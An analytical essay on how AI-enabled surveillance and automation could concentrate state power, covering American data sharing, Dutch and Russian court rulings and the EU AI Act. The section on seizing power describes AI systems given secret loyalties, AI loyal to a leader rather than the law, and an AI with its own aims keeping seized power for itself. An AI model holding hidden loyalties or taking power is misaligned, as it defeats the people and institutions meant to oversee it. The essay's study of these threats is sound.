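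A government can have fewer protests in most years and still be at risk of a sudden revolt. Suppose a province usually has 20 small protests a year about unpaid wages, and AI helps the police stop 15 of them. The official in charge meets the stability target, and the province seems content to the central government. But the workers still haven't been paid, and if they all protest in the same week, the government will have had less warning than before. Timur Kuran's account of feigned loyalty predicts this kind of surprise, while in Dragu and Lupu's model, better technology can make a ruler safer in the end. The Chinese contract data cannot show which is right, because the events they record were mostly local and no uprising threatened the government in the years they cover.

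Even if surveillance leaves rulers open to surprise, their opponents may not benefit. A government that finds the organisers early may need to arrest only a few people. Iran's government did not prevent the uprising and killed people on a far larger scale to end it.

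## From an agency's control to concentrated power

An agency can control many parts of people's lives while power in the state stays spread out. Suppose a children's department can search every record in its town and visit any family. The mayor still cannot read its files, a judge decides whether it may remove a child, and the council sets its budget. Power becomes concentrated only if someone takes command of what the department has built and the people who could obstruct that person can no longer do so.

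### Four further steps

Getting from the department's control to concentrated power would usually take four steps:

1. Officials join records that separate bodies used to hold. A tax office knows where people live, a health programme knows who is ill, and the police know who attended a march. Anyone who can search all three can find a marcher's home and state of health.
2. The executive, meaning a president or prime minister and the officials who answer to them, gains command of the joined records. A statistics office that links records but turns down every request from ministers has taken the first step without the second.
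3. The executive comes to need fewer officials, and so fewer people who might refuse an order.
4. Opponents find it harder to organise, because the government can identify their leaders early or because people are afraid to join them.

The third step can matter even if hardly any official would refuse. Suppose an unlawful order to find and detain protesters needs the cooperation of 300 officials, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is about 5%. If software replaces all but 10 of the officials, that chance rises to about 90%. One refusal does not always stop an order, since a superior can replace the official. Officials also often do what their colleagues do, but identical copies of an AI model would behave even more alike, so whoever configures the model in effect decides for all the copies.

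The best evidence for the fourth step is the Chinese research on facial recognition and protest. There is much less evidence for the third step. Chinese police departments hired fewer people after buying AI, but nobody has measured whether police refused fewer orders.

### Six systems in six countries

Sania, Ziosi and Barez's 2026 comparison is one of the few attempts to study how such steps happen under different kinds of government. It included only systems that used AI for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information, and it selected cases from different political regimes.

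| System | Where | What it does | What the comparison found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Read number plates in more than 6,000 cities | Police gave vague reasons for searches, which made audits ineffective |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Help 13 police forces identify suspects in the street | Operators have wide discretion and follow inconsistent procedures |
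| Smart Check | Amsterdam | Flagged welfare applications for investigation | The city ended it after finding bias |
| Lavender | Gaza | Recommended people to the Israeli military as targets | About 10% of identifications were wrong, and analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang | Flags residents for police investigation | Advanced sensors fed fairly crude rules for detention |
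| Sfera | Moscow | Recognises faces in the metro | Police used it to detain 141 people over protests in 2022 |

Sania and colleagues followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, the public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, launch, oversight, safeguards and current state. At each stage they looked for features that strengthened one of six authoritarian practices. Three involve direct control: expanding the power to coerce, controlling information and repressing people before they act. Two weaken accountability: removing oversight and keeping safeguards that nobody enforces. The sixth is drawing boundaries that exclude particular groups.

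They expected the features to differ between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear pattern by regime. Recurring features included joined databases, police use of administrative records, gaps in regulation, and users who ignored the safeguards. Governments or vendors justified four of the six systems as public safety or law enforcement, and three followed a security crisis. The Moscow system began as a way to make paying for the metro easier. The police later used it to arrest past protesters ahead of public holidays, when no protest was under way.

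Centralised systems can escape oversight because few people outside the executive have the power to stop them. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data, for instance, exempts the police and security services from its restrictions. Flock's network, by contrast, escapes oversight partly because businesses, homeowners' associations and private residents own much of the data and generally face weaker rules than the police do. Informal sharing also lets federal agencies get round state laws on number-plate data, and the company cannot detect abuse by its users. A driver who suspects an improper search may not know whether to complain to the homeowners' association, the police or Flock.

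Suppose 100 towns each run their own cameras and let the others search them. If a court stops one town from sharing, 99 towns remain in the network, and opponents may have to bring 99 more cases. Separate ownership does make it harder for a president to command the whole network, since each town could refuse, but it protects people only if access is separate too. If every town has already opened its cameras to a shared search tool, the president needs access to only one account.

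The comparison is weaker evidence about how often AI systems contribute to authoritarian practices, because Sania and colleagues selected systems used for surveillance or policing, then looked for features that enable control and left features that restrain it to future work. They had no group of ordinary systems, such as software for scheduling hospital appointments, so they could not check whether joined databases are just as common there. If they are, joined databases alone cannot explain why some systems become tools of repression.

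Systems with the same features can also have different consequences. The comparison includes both Smart Check, which ended after a pilot, and the Xinjiang platform, which was used to send people to camps. Sania and colleagues also list "encoding of protected group characteristics" as a feature of Smart Check, although the model did not use nationality or gender. Amsterdam had test results that the official in charge could cite when ending the project. Sania and colleagues recommend that governments set such tests, and the results that would count as failure, before any pilot begins.

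### Joined records in the United States

The United States has become a test case for the first two steps. In March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order titled *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. The order required agency heads to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records, and to seek access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The stated reason was that agencies miss fraud and duplicate payments when they cannot see one another's files. This reason resembles the English government's case for sharing records about children, and it is true but incomplete. But the order came from the president, so the push to join records was not simply drift within an agency.

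Tax records soon became part of immigration enforcement. In July 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people suspected of being in the country unlawfully, according to *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026). After Watergate exposed abuses of tax records, Congress barred the IRS from sharing them with other agencies except under strict conditions. One is that ICE must supply an address for the taxpayer. But the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real postcode.

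The IRS had shared 47,289 records, less than 4% of the number sought, when a judge blocked the policy. *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the judge ruled in November 2025 and that a unanimous appeals court upheld the decision on 8 September 2026. The government had argued that the block hindered law enforcement, which Judge Cornelia Pillard called "a gripe with Congress, not the court". Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing* explains that the order is a preliminary injunction and that the appeals court found only that the arrangement probably breaks the law. A final judgment could still go the other way.

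The tax case also bears on how much a government depends on its officials. Pillard objected that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". An employee reading each request would probably have questioned an address that consisted of five digits. Simple matching software was enough to remove that check, without advanced AI. The acting head of the IRS, Melanie Krause, resigned soon after the government signed the agreement in April 2025, but the sharing went ahead. So an agency head's refusal may achieve little if the president can appoint someone else.

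In June 2025 federal health officials also gave the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, data on millions of people enrolled in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The government said it wanted to ensure that only people entitled to benefits received them. In August a federal judge in California stopped ICE from using data from the states that had sued. In December the same judge allowed it to use basic details such as addresses, but not medical records. Families cannot easily tell which of their details ICE may use, and some may avoid seeing a doctor to be safe, which is the loss of cooperation that Dragu and Polborn's model predicts.

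"Catch and Revoke" is the closest of these programmes to political control. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to review student visa holders' social media for apparent support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and would cancel the visas of those it found. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said later that month that the department might have revoked more than 300 visas. He argued that the country had admitted people to study, not to disrupt its universities. The government presented the policy as a defence of national security and of Jewish students.

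University teachers sued, and in September 2025 Judge William Young in Boston ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation because of pro-Palestinian speech. Some noncitizen academics testified that they had given up protests or writing out of fear. This is direct evidence that such threats discourage people from organising, though it does not show how many others did the same.

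The trial gives less support to the idea that AI was essential. A Homeland Security official testified that analysts had written 100 to 200 reports after examining about 5,000 names, mostly from Canary Mission, a private website that lists critics of Israel. A team of analysts with a list that activists had already compiled was enough to identify prominent protesters. AI would matter more if the government wanted to search the posts of every visa holder, including those no activist had noticed.

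### Limits set by AI companies

When AI does work that officials used to do, the company that supplies it may gain some of their power to refuse. Anthropic's contract terms with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The government wanted Anthropic to relax the terms, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic wrote publicly that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that a few uses of AI, including mass domestic surveillance, can undermine democratic values. It supported lawful foreign intelligence work.

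The Pentagon's spokesman replied that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, DW reported. That leaves open what counts as surveillance. American agencies can buy personal data, such as the movements of mobile phones, from commercial brokers, often without a warrant. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* argues that such data was central to the dispute.

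OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War in February 2026 and amended it within days. The original terms covered only "private information", which did not rule out data bought from brokers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The amended terms prohibit deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially acquired data. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

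The amendment closed a gap, but Tech Policy Press asks how a ban on "intentional" surveillance applies to people whose records turn up by accident. Suppose an analyst searches purchased phone location data for a foreign suspect and finds 40 Americans who were in the same hotel. The analyst was not looking for them, so the clause may not settle whether the system can summarise where they went next.

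In response to Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the government told other agencies and military contractors to cut ties with it. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down these measures as "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

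A month later, in a parallel case, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's risk label on Anthropic under a 2018 supply chain law. The label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not to punish Anthropic's views on regulation. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company has asked the court to reconsider.

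The court also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Software can therefore obstruct an order much as an official can, but people disagree about whether it should. The majority held that the president and the secretary of war must balance the risks. A democratic argument for this is that voters can remove a president but not a company's managers. But a president who wants to surveil voters is a poor judge of how much surveillance is acceptable.

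Limits set by companies also work less well than refusals by officials, because the government can go to another supplier. A few refusals can cause serious trouble for an order that requires 300 particular officials, but if any one of five suppliers would be enough, all five have to refuse. Even if each had an independent 70% chance of refusing, the chance that all five did would be only 17%. A rule that bound every supplier would avoid this weakness, but only a legislature could make one.

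### Seizing power with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, take the third step to its extreme. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers, officials and much of the public to cooperate, and any of these groups could refuse. If AI could do their work, a small group might be able to seize a country without them. The argument describes three ways in which this could happen:

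- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to that leader and not to the law.
- Someone who helps to build AI systems could give them a secret loyalty, which would persist after the government or army had put them to work.
- A small group could get exclusive access to much better AI than anyone else has, and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons.

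Only the first of these routes has much to do with harm-reducing agencies. If a police force automates patrols to cut crime, a later leader will have a force with fewer people who can refuse orders, even if the chief who automated the patrols did not want a coup. The other two routes could bypass such agencies completely.

The argument assumes, first, that human refusal has been an important check. The South Korean soldiers who held back in 2024 support this, but in January 2026 Iran's government found enough people willing to shoot, including foreign militias. Refusal probably matters most when soldiers sympathise with the crowd or expect the leader to fail. If so, AI would remove a check that sometimes works, and the loss would be greater in South Korea than in Iran.

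It also depends on AI being able to replace enough of the people involved. AI can already read files, search footage and draft orders, but people still have to make most arrests, as in Xinjiang. Until robots can make those arrests, AI can at most reduce the number of people a leader has to win over. Even that could be decisive if those people are carefully chosen and well paid.

The assumption that the AI would obey the leader is harder to defend. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that to seize power, the leader would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. An AI with its own aims could then keep the power for itself. This risk gives leaders a reason not to attempt a coup, but a reckless leader might try anyway.

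*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a less dramatic form of the same problem. Rulers have always needed and feared their security forces. AI changes what they have to fear, because it makes the state more capable but leaves the leader dependent on AI agents and the companies that run them. Officials might still sign every order, but the computer systems would determine which orders anyone can carry out. Rulers traditionally protect themselves by dividing their forces so that no single force can overthrow them. Dividing AI suppliers helps only if no group of suppliers can block every way of regaining control.

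Suppose a president can regain control of an automated police force by switching it off, moving it to other computers or replacing its model. If all three options depend on the same cloud company, that company can block the president by itself, but if each depends on a different company, all three companies have to act together to do so. The same is true for a parliament that wants to take the police force back from the president.

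A coup may not be the most likely way for a leader to gain power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research finding that democracies now erode more often because elected leaders expand their own powers than because someone overthrows the government. A president who takes command of joined records and dismisses the officials who object is expanding power in this way. There might be no single day alarming enough to bring out a crowd, so the argument about coups could direct attention to the wrong moment by focusing on one decisive act.

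### Gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the state even if nobody tried to take it. In its account, governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. This dependence restrains even dictators, who need people to run the police. As AI takes over this work, the state would need its citizens less, and elections alone might not keep it responsive to them.

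The argument covers taxation, policing and law. If most tax revenue came from the profits of AI companies, a government would have less reason to keep its people healthy and educated. An automated police force would have fewer members who could refuse an order, and better surveillance might let it stop protests before they put any pressure on the government. If AI drafted and interpreted laws, citizens might find them too complicated to challenge. Meanwhile, crime and petty corruption could fall, so the state might look better run than before.

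This argument is closer to drift than the argument about coups is. A children's department that automates its casework to save money moves slightly in this direction without any political aim. But Kulveit and colleagues think a great deal of power could pass to AI systems rather than to a few people, so that eventually even those at the top, who might benefit at first, would have little influence.

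Their main historical evidence is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on taxing its citizens. Many such states are autocracies. The evidence is contested, however. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Michael Ross argued in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil had helped autocrats survive since about 1980. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions may survive when a state depends less on its citizens. But Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs Norwegians to run its schools, police and army.

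Pensioners are another partial test. Most no longer work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, which suggests that votes can protect people whose labour the state does not need. But most pensioners used to work, and the workers who pay for them expect to retire too. That arrangement would end if hardly anyone worked.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to force governments to automate. Armies face this pressure because a slower army may lose a war, but the pressure on a welfare office is much weaker. Amsterdam dropped Smart Check and went back to caseworkers without becoming vulnerable to a rival city. If people can keep running welfare and child protection, the civilian part of the state could remain more dependent on them than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, although tight budgets encourage automation.

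Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In its scenario, companies grow richer, influence politics and grow richer again, while the public offers no serious opposition. Historically, people have organised against technologies, and countries have adopted them at different speeds or reversed course. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. The expectation of powerful AI might itself provoke a political upheaval long before AI could do most people's jobs.

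The American lawsuits over tax records and visas are opposition of this kind. Jedlička is right that a forecast that leaves out opposition is incomplete, but the objection shows only that the outcome is not inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and reply that pressure in one area spreads to others, so a state trying to protect workers, for example, would face lobbying from companies that profit from replacing them. Neither side measures how strong the pressure or the resistance would be. Which is stronger may depend on timing, since resistance is easiest while the state still needs the people who resist.

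### The case for preventive policing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that extensive surveillance could become necessary for survival. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour. Most have been beneficial or mixed, and none so far has been a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom thinks cities could not have survived for long if anyone could have built one at home from ordinary materials.

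Bostrom's argument about policing then runs as follows:

1. Continued research may eventually produce a weapon that is very destructive and easy for individuals to make.
2. Among billions of people, at least a few would use it, whatever the penalty.
3. Punishing them afterwards would be too late, so the state would have to stop nearly all of them beforehand.
4. If nobody could keep the weapon's ingredients or instructions out of reach, that would require watching nearly everyone.

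Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. Bostrom argues that if there were a black ball of this kind, the choice might be between such a system and ruin. He leaves open whether any black ball exists, accepts that the system could help a despotic government, and does not propose building it now.

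Under the threshold rule, an agency should act on even a tiny risk when a miss is almost infinitely bad. Suppose it counts a needless investigation as 1 and a missed attacker as a billion. It should then investigate anyone whose risk is above about one in a billion. If one person in 100 million would use the weapon, the average person's risk is ten times that threshold, so the agency should investigate everyone. Unlike the agencies in the earlier examples, this one hasn't distorted the weights to suit itself, and its conclusion is correct if the numbers are right.

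At the same rate of one in 100 million, there would be about 80 attackers worldwide. If the system had an independent 99% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all 80 would be only about 45%. To raise that to 99%, it could miss no more than about one attacker in 8,000. A state that accepted total surveillance could therefore lose its freedom and still be destroyed by an attacker the system missed. Even a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would flag 80,000 innocent people, but officers might manage to check that many cases, so the misses are the harder problem.

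The economist Bryan Caplan had already raised a different objection in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argued that a totalitarian government that lasted forever would itself be a catastrophe, and that new technology could make one more stable by helping it find dissenters. Fear of other disasters might then lead people to accept such a government, even though it is the disaster they should fear most. Weighing Bostrom's panopticon means comparing the probability of a black ball with that of permanent tyranny, and nobody has good estimates of either. A panopticon is also easier to justify after someone has invented the weapon than before.

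Others argue that there are options between watching everyone and watching nobody. Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling enriched uranium and inspecting the places that can produce it, which requires no record of anyone's friendships or political views. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in a 2018 talk that surveillance could also reveal much less. A dog trained to smell explosives can check a bag without revealing what else is in it, and software might do the same for files or messages. Controls on materials would fail against a weapon made from everyday things, as Bostrom's example is meant to show, but narrow searches would still be possible and would give a ruler far less information to use against opponents.

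Bostrom's argument, if it is sound, therefore supports only a system that detects one kind of weapon and is run by people whom courts and legislatures can check. It does not justify letting an immigration office search tax records or a president read students' posts. The danger is that an agency charged with preventing the worst imaginable harm can describe almost any record as relevant to that task, and will have an unusually good reason to keep its methods secret.

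## Laws, courts and public opinion as limits

A surveillance system is much less dangerous if courts and legislatures can restrain the people who run it. European courts have stopped particular systems, but agencies have sometimes continued similar work under another law. The European Union has banned some kinds of scoring, though many risk scores probably remain legal. Public opinion is a less reliable limit, because agencies usually flag only a minority of voters.

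### The Dutch SyRI ruling

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI ("system risk indication") to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Councils, benefit agencies, the tax office and the immigration service could pool their records on a neighbourhood, and the social affairs ministry ran them through a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more for rarer signs, and flagged anyone whose total passed a threshold. A household could therefore score highly partly for being unusual. Knowing this would have given people a reason to live more conventionally, but the model was secret.

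Civil rights groups sued, and The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the law behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion. The groups also argued that SyRI's projects had produced no results, but the court said the government did not have to prove in advance that the system worked.

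SyRI failed on proportionality, which requires a fair balance between a measure's purpose and its intrusion into private life. The court had two main objections:

- Nobody outside the government could check the system. The government kept the model and its warning signs secret, and did not tell people that it had processed their records or reported them as a risk. They could hardly defend themselves, and the court could not tell whether the model discriminated. This was a real danger, because the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.
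- Nobody independent reviewed whether a project needed so much data. The court found it "hard to imagine" any personal data that the law excluded. Each agency judged only whether its own records were necessary. The tax office might reasonably decide that a project needed people's incomes, and the council that it needed their addresses, without anyone considering what the combined file would reveal.

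The court struck down section 65 of the law, which covered SyRI, but left in place section 64, which lets the same agencies pool data to fight fraud. It did not object to risk profiles in general, and it declined to order the government to publish its models or destroy the data.

SyRI ended, but similar searches continued. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* found that the authorities had singled out dozens of low-income neighbourhoods for data-driven profiling. One warning sign was being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. In response, the minister ordered an outside review.

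In November 2023 the Dutch government told parliament that the agencies would start no new neighbourhood projects until they had finished a privacy assessment (Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment, *Misbruik en oneigenlijk gebruik op het gebied van belastingen, sociale zekerheid*, 2023). The ministers' letter allowed existing projects to continue, although Lighthouse Reports' *Automating Distrust* describes the decision as a halt to all such projects.

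The agencies gave up the neighbourhood approach only in 2025, because too few of them still supported it. According to a second letter, the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment's *Misbruik en oneigenlijk gebruik op het gebied van belastingen, sociale zekerheid* (2025), they will now share data under section 64 for projects on particular themes, possibly including migrant workers. They are also exploring permanent regional teams, although the minister promised that no data-sharing project would start until its safeguards were in place. The court stopped one system, but press attention and the agencies' own doubts probably did more to end the neighbourhood searches.

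Meanwhile, parliament gave other agencies a firmer legal basis for pooling data. Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) lists four partnerships that the new law has covered since March 2025, which deal with matters such as organised crime, money laundering and domestic violence. Privacy First's *Civil rights coalition* calls the law "Super SyRI" and more sweeping than the original. The law does not replace SyRI, since it does not cover the benefit fraud teams. SyRI's law did not require the authorities to tell people that they were exchanging their data, but the new law does, with some exceptions, as Computable reports.

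### Glukhin v Russia

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin demonstrated alone in Moscow with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police found pictures of him online and identified him in less than two days. They traced him through the city's metro cameras and arrested him a week after the protest. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to give notice of the demonstration.

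In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights to private life and free expression. Russian law let police use facial recognition for any offence, however minor, and did not require them to record its use, so Glukhin could not prove that they had used it to find him. The court accepted that they had, partly because the government offered no other explanation for how they found him so fast. It awarded him €9,800 plus €6,400 in costs.

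The judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* did not settle whether facial recognition can be lawful in other cases. Cocito (2024) explains that police may not use it indiscriminately to identify protesters without detailed rules and adequate safeguards. A police force that wrote better rules could therefore still expand its use of facial recognition.

In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force paused its use of the technology, then resumed it after the College of Policing issued national guidance.

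The Glukhin ruling probably changed little in Moscow. Russia had stopped communicating with the court in March 2022 and left the Convention system that September. By then Moscow had more than 220,000 cameras with live facial recognition, up from about 3,000 in 2017. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that the judgment still sets a precedent for the Convention's remaining members, including Britain.

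### The EU's bans on scoring

Courts usually act after an agency has used a system on someone. The EU's AI Act instead prohibits certain uses in advance. The two bans that matter most for harm-reducing agencies have applied since 2 February 2025.

The ban on social scoring covers AI that rates people over time from their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. It would probably prohibit a public body from refusing someone housing because of their political posts, as under Tirole's bundled score. But a child protection score built from earlier reports of abuse is probably legal, because it uses relevant data for a related purpose.

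The ban on crime prediction covers AI that estimates a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police may not use a man's age, debts and address alone to predict that he will become a burglar. If his fingerprints turn up at a burglary, software may help an officer assess his involvement, because the Act makes an exception for human assessments already based on objective facts linked to a crime. Forecasts about places, such as PredPol's, usually fall outside the ban because they do not score individuals. The Act also allows tools that assess people's past criminal behaviour, but classes them as "high-risk" and sets extra conditions for them.

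Some of the systems that did the most harm would fall outside both bans, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt, for example, used a fixed rule that divided a year's income by 26. SyRI might also fall outside the bans, since the Hague court saw no sign that it used machine learning in practice. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security.

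The penalties are much harsher for companies than for agencies. A company that breaks a ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether to fine its public authorities at all. A police force that breaks a ban might therefore face no fine, although a court could still order it to stop.

Enforcement of the bans is only beginning. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the European Commission would start enforcing them on August 2, sharing the work with national authorities. A Danish regulator has finished its first inspections for banned AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other things (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). The bans remain largely untested in policing and welfare.

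The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It rolled back none of the Act's bans and added two more, according to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the new bans cover AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and apply from 2 December 2026.

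The amendment also delayed the rules for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Those rules cover many of the police and welfare scores that the Act does not ban, and they impose requirements including documentation and human oversight. Until then, an agency that narrowly avoids the bans faces few duties under the Act, though data protection and human rights law still apply.

### Testing and spreading in Britain

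The AI Act does not bind British police, and Britain's approach is to test tools and spread the ones that work. Wilding and Burgess report that the College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, is examining about 100 AI tools already in use, including some for predictive policing. Its head, Andy Marsh, wants to evaluate them rigorously and spread the good ones "like wildfire through policing". Marsh was chief constable of Avon and Somerset while the force was building its risk models.

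In its January 2026 white paper on police reform, the UK government also promised more than £115 million over three years for AI in policing and an increase in live facial recognition vans from 10 to 50, while the Home Office was still consulting on what the law on facial recognition should be. The Home Office proposed a new oversight body that would take over the work of the biometrics commissioner, a post that had recently been empty for almost a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. In the EU, police may use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally need approval from a court or independent authority first.

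Testing limits an agency only if someone acts on results the agency dislikes. In December 2025 the Guardian reported on software that compares suspects' faces with police photographs. Tests had shown that it produced more false matches for women and Black people. Police chiefs raised the threshold for a match, which reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that produced a possible suspect from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision. The threshold rule predicts this reversal for an agency that suffers more from a missed suspect than from a false match.

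Independent evaluation gives outsiders evidence they can use against a system. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general audited PredPol. *Illusion of AI neutrality* (Butt, 2026) describes the results: officers spent 41% more time in the predicted areas in 2018 than in 2017, but vehicle-related crime fell by only 3%. The city's police dropped the software in 2020, but their chief blamed its cost, so the audit may not have been decisive. Amsterdam's decision to stop Smart Check is better evidence that a test can change what an agency does.

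A tool could pass a British test that counted only arrests or solved crimes and still do considerable harm to innocent people. The College would also need to count false positives and track how police forces used a tool after its trial ended.

### Limits on data

A purpose limit allows an agency to use data only for certain tasks. The agency then gains less from collecting records for uses it might think of later, and anyone who takes control of the records has to break or change the law to use them for other tasks. The American tax case shows that such a limit can work if a court enforces it.

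British passport photographs show how far the use of personal data can spread without a firm limit. People supply the photographs to get a travel document, but police also run facial recognition searches on them, which may have helped to solve serious crimes. Biometric Update's *Clandestine facial recognition searches of civil databases by UK police surge* (2025) reports that police made 2 such searches in 2020 and 417 in 2023, according to figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained.

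A deletion date limits how much data an agency can build up. If an agency adds records on 10,000 people a year and never deletes them, it will have records on 100,000 people after ten years. If it deletes each record after two years, it will never have records on more than about 20,000, and a later government will inherit a much smaller database.

Britain offers one of the clearest cases of a court and a legislature reducing the data an agency holds. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against its practice of indefinitely keeping the DNA profiles of people who had not been convicted. Parliament passed new limits in 2012, and the government then deleted more than 1.7 million profiles taken from innocent adults and from children. The police still keep the profiles of most convicted adults.

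Deletion can have a side effect if software plans patrols from the remaining records, because the feedback loop runs faster when old incidents expire.

### Limits on flags

Other rules limit what an agency does with its data. The table applies three rules to the agency in the invented town that counted only 1 of the 20 points of harm from each false positive, and counted 99 points for each missed case.

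| Rule | Threshold | People flagged | False positives | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1% | 10,000 | 9,350 | 180 |
| Appeals | 2% | 10,000 | 9,350 | 180 |
| Cap of 1,000 flags | Set by the cap | 1,000 | 800 | 630 |
| Charge of 19 points for each false positive | 17% | 1,000 | 800 | 630 |

The row for appeals assumes that one in 20 wrongly flagged people appeals and wins, and that the agency has to make up for the full 20 points of harm. This adds an average of 1 point to the agency's loss from each false positive, too little to change whom it flags. Appeals would have more effect if more people used them, but people cannot appeal a flag they don't know about, which was one of the problems with SyRI. A successful appeal may also help only the person who brings it. Several people won cases against Robodebt without changing how the department treated everyone else.

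A cap on the number of people an agency can flag makes it choose those at highest risk. A better risk score then improves its choices without lengthening its list. Legal caps seem rare, but a shortage of investigators has the same effect, and the Colorado trial took place under such a shortage. An agency could get around a cap by calling additional flags "reviews". A fixed cap would also be too low if the number of real cases rose suddenly.

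A charge makes the agency pay for the harm it does to people it wrongly investigates. To set the charge, the legislature needs to know how much harm a mistaken flag does, but not how many flags are right, as it would for a cap. Identifying the mistaken flags is harder. When a social worker visits a family and finds no abuse, the visit may have been needless, or it may have prevented abuse by offering help in time. A charge could therefore punish successful prevention, and an agency could avoid it by leaving cases open.

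Governments compensate people for some false positives, but this usually does little to change an agency's behaviour because the money comes from another budget. Germany pays €75 for each day someone is wrongly detained, and the Netherlands compensates victims of the childcare benefits scandal. In both countries the treasury pays, so a police force or tax office can repeat a mistake without losing any of its own money.

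### Why a majority may support expansion

A legislature would have to pass any of these rules, and voters may not ask it to, even if a system does more harm than good. Suppose a system makes each of the town's 100,000 residents a little safer, a benefit worth 1 point a year to each, but wrongly flags 6,000 people, which harms each of them by 20 points. The total harm is 120,000 points and the total benefit is 100,000, so the town would be better off without the system.

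But suppose 5,000 of the false positives fall on the 10,000 people who live in one poor district. Each of them expects to lose 10 points and gain 1. The other 90,000 residents each expect to lose about 0.2 points and gain 1, so if everyone votes in their own interest, 90% vote for the system. If the false positives fell evenly, everyone would expect to lose 1.2 points and gain 1, so nobody would support it. Concentrating searches in a few neighbourhoods, as the Dutch agencies did, can therefore make a harmful system more popular.

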